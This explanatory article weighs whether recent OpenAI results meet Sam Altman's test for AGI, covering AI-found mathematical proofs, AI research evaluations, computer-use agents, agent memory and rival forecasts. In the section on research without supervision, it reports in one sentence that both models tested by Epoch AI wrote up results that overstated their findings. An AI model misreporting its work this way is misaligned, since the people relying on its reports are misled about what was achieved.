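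On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. According to Live Science's September article *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent if all of them ran throughout. The proof, which software has checked, shows that the equations describing fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Altman has an inside view of OpenAI's research, but he told Fortune that he had not expected to see this so soon.

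How much the agents invented is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters for Altman's test because carrying out someone else's idea, however quickly, is less inventive than having the idea. It doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of a blow-up with no outside force, also relying heavily on AI.

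A broader test came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372, about 9 per cent. This is in some ways better evidence than Navier–Stokes, because it includes the failures and the model had little human guidance after the prompt. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Readers have to check the rest by hand. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day.

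In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar explained that month that the papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The model proved the main result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. Of the three achievements, this one fits the word "invents" most naturally, because the model had to come up with an object that nobody knew existed.

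Together these results meet Altman's test in mathematics, but they don't quite confirm his prediction. He expected Astra to be the first model to invent things that matter, and the results came from systems OpenAI has not released. The company's mathematical example at Astra's launch was more modest. Axios reported that Astra had helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers.

The results also fall short of the stricter tests he once set for superintelligence. At Cambridge in 2023 he asked for novel physics. The Navier–Stokes proof adds to what is known about equations that physicists have used since the nineteenth century, but it does not provide a new law of nature. He later told Die Welt that superintelligence would begin with discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. Mathematicians had failed to solve both the Navier–Stokes and the Poincaré problems for decades,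 which suggests that they could not have solved them on their own, but nobody can show that they would have kept failing.

### Research without supervision

Outsiders have found models less capable at AI research, and OpenAI does not expect an automated researcher until 2028. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a way of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models had not seen the human method, which was necessary for a fair test. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found.

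Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Altman had said in July that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold of AGI. If he was right, a system can come close to his idea of AGI while achieving less than a sixth of what human researchers did on a problem in OpenAI's own field. That is possible if the threshold is a median co-worker, who could not have invented the method either, but much harder to accept if it is the ability to invent new things that matter.

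In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few for a success rate, and the judges had their own answers to compare with. Still, the agents failed at deciding what to try and working out what the results meant, where OpenAI's staff also find their own agents weak.

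Both studies may understate what OpenAI's models can do. Kirgis and colleagues published before Astra's release, and the two models that Epoch tested on an unseen method did not include Astra. The share of day-long research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without help nearly tripled between March and October. The internal model that constructed exotic spheres in December might do much better on Epoch's test, though success in mathematics does not guarantee it.

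### Ordinary work

The charter's test covers most paid work, and OpenAI's main evidence on this point is Astra's ability to use a computer. In demonstrations that Axios described, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says Astra can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement. Hermes describes a job-search task that Astra finished in 2 minutes 51 seconds. OpenAI says the same task would take a person five hours, which is about a hundred times as long.

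Brockman told Stratechery that for the previous two years, AI systems could use a program only if someone had written a connector for it, and a lot of software has no interface to connect to. He called a model that can work from the screen, as a person does, "almost this universal connector". This removes an obstacle to meeting the charter's test, because much office work happens in programs that earlier agents could not operate. But Brockman conceded that companies still need guardrails, oversight and ways to track what the agents do, and said OpenAI was working on all of these.

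Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations, and Axios warned at the launch that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

Altman's evidence of economic value is anecdotal. He told Axios about someone who used an earlier model to build software and sold it to 50 people for around $500 a month, and about a computer game that he thinks only OpenAI's staff would find funny. The Next Web called this "a hypothesis with anecdotes attached". It noted that Americans filed a record number of business applications in the first half of 2026, more than three million, but that the boom began during the pandemic, before chatbots were very useful.

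Even if many such businesses succeed, they would be weak evidence for AGI as the charter defines it. Altman argues that AI makes it worthwhile to write software for a few thousand users, which nobody would have paid engineers to do before. This adds to the world's valuable work, but the charter's definition depends on whether machines do the existing work better than people.

AI has probably changed programming more than any other job. Altman told Collison about a "crazy moment" when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped working. Collison suggested that everyone had forgotten how to code, and Altman replied, "not all the way". Brockman said that software engineers were becoming more like managers, who supply "the vision, the judgment, the feedback". By these accounts, agents now do most of the typing but people still direct them, which fits poorly with the charter's requirement that AGI be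 "highly autonomous".

OpenAI has published better figures on its own researchers than anyone seems to have on lawyers, accountants or office managers. Its agents still fail at most day-long research tasks when they work alone. If they performed similarly in other office jobs, they would be far from outperforming humans at most valuable work. But research may be unusually hard for them, so they could well do better at bookkeeping. An independent trial on a broad sample of paid tasks would be much better evidence than more demonstrations.

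### Learning on the job

Altman had said that GPT-5 was not AGI because it could not keep learning on its own. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that agents had become so useful because they could write things down, and asked whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously.

Brockman replied that the real question is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs. He called it a matter of "details" whether the system stores its memories in the model itself or in notes. He was amazed at how far OpenAI had got with a simple scratchpad, a file in which an agent records what it will need later. He said that two years earlier, people would have thought models needed to take in far more text at once.

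If notes count as learning, OpenAI has partly addressed Altman's objection to GPT-5. An agent with a scratchpad can remember that a client pays late or how a firm wants its invoices numbered. Notes help less with skills. A trainee who wrote down everything a good negotiator said would still need practice, and would improve with each attempt in ways that are hard to put into words. A median human co-worker learns this way without trying. Brockman did not claim that Astra can, and said that people would see in the future how memory improves.

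### How others date AGI

Altman's date for AGI is earlier than those of two prominent forecasters at Google DeepMind, OpenAI's rival, but some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said so when Astra came out, according to The Next Web. Nvidia sells the processors that AI companies use to train their models, so he benefits from excitement about AI.

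| Forecaster | When he spoke | What he expects | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI, which he calls "blurry" | Already here, in his personal view |
| Huang | September 2026 | AGI, with no definition reported | Already here |
| Altman | August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65 per cent likely before 2028 |
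| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is close to Altman's median co-worker. Digg reported in November that Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional estimate. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has a much more demanding standard for AGI. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

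Much of the disagreement about dates comes from different definitions of AGI. The people who say that AGI is already here define it most vaguely. Hassabis, who gives the latest date, has the hardest test, which would require a system to work out on its own that physics needed a new theory of gravity. OpenAI's models, by contrast, solved problems that mathematicians had already stated. Someone could therefore believe both that Altman will have what he calls AGI in December and that what Hassabis calls AGI will not arrive until 2029.

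Legg's forecast is easier to compare with Altman's because he gave a probability and a fairly similar definition. He gave Minimal AGI a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, which leaves about thirteen months from late November 2026. If it has not arrived yet and is equally likely to arrive on any given day, that implies only about a 9 per cent chance by the end of 2026. Legg may well not think the chance is spread so evenly, but on almost any pattern his figure for 2026 would be well below 65 per cent. Altman told TIME that he expected a system by the end of that year, so he presumably thought it more likely than not.

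Part of that gap may come from the word "internal". If Legg is thinking of systems that the public can examine, his date should be some months later than Altman's, which is for a system in the laboratory. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and launched it the following March. After a similar delay, a model finished in December 2026 would come out around the middle of 2027, still well before Legg's date.
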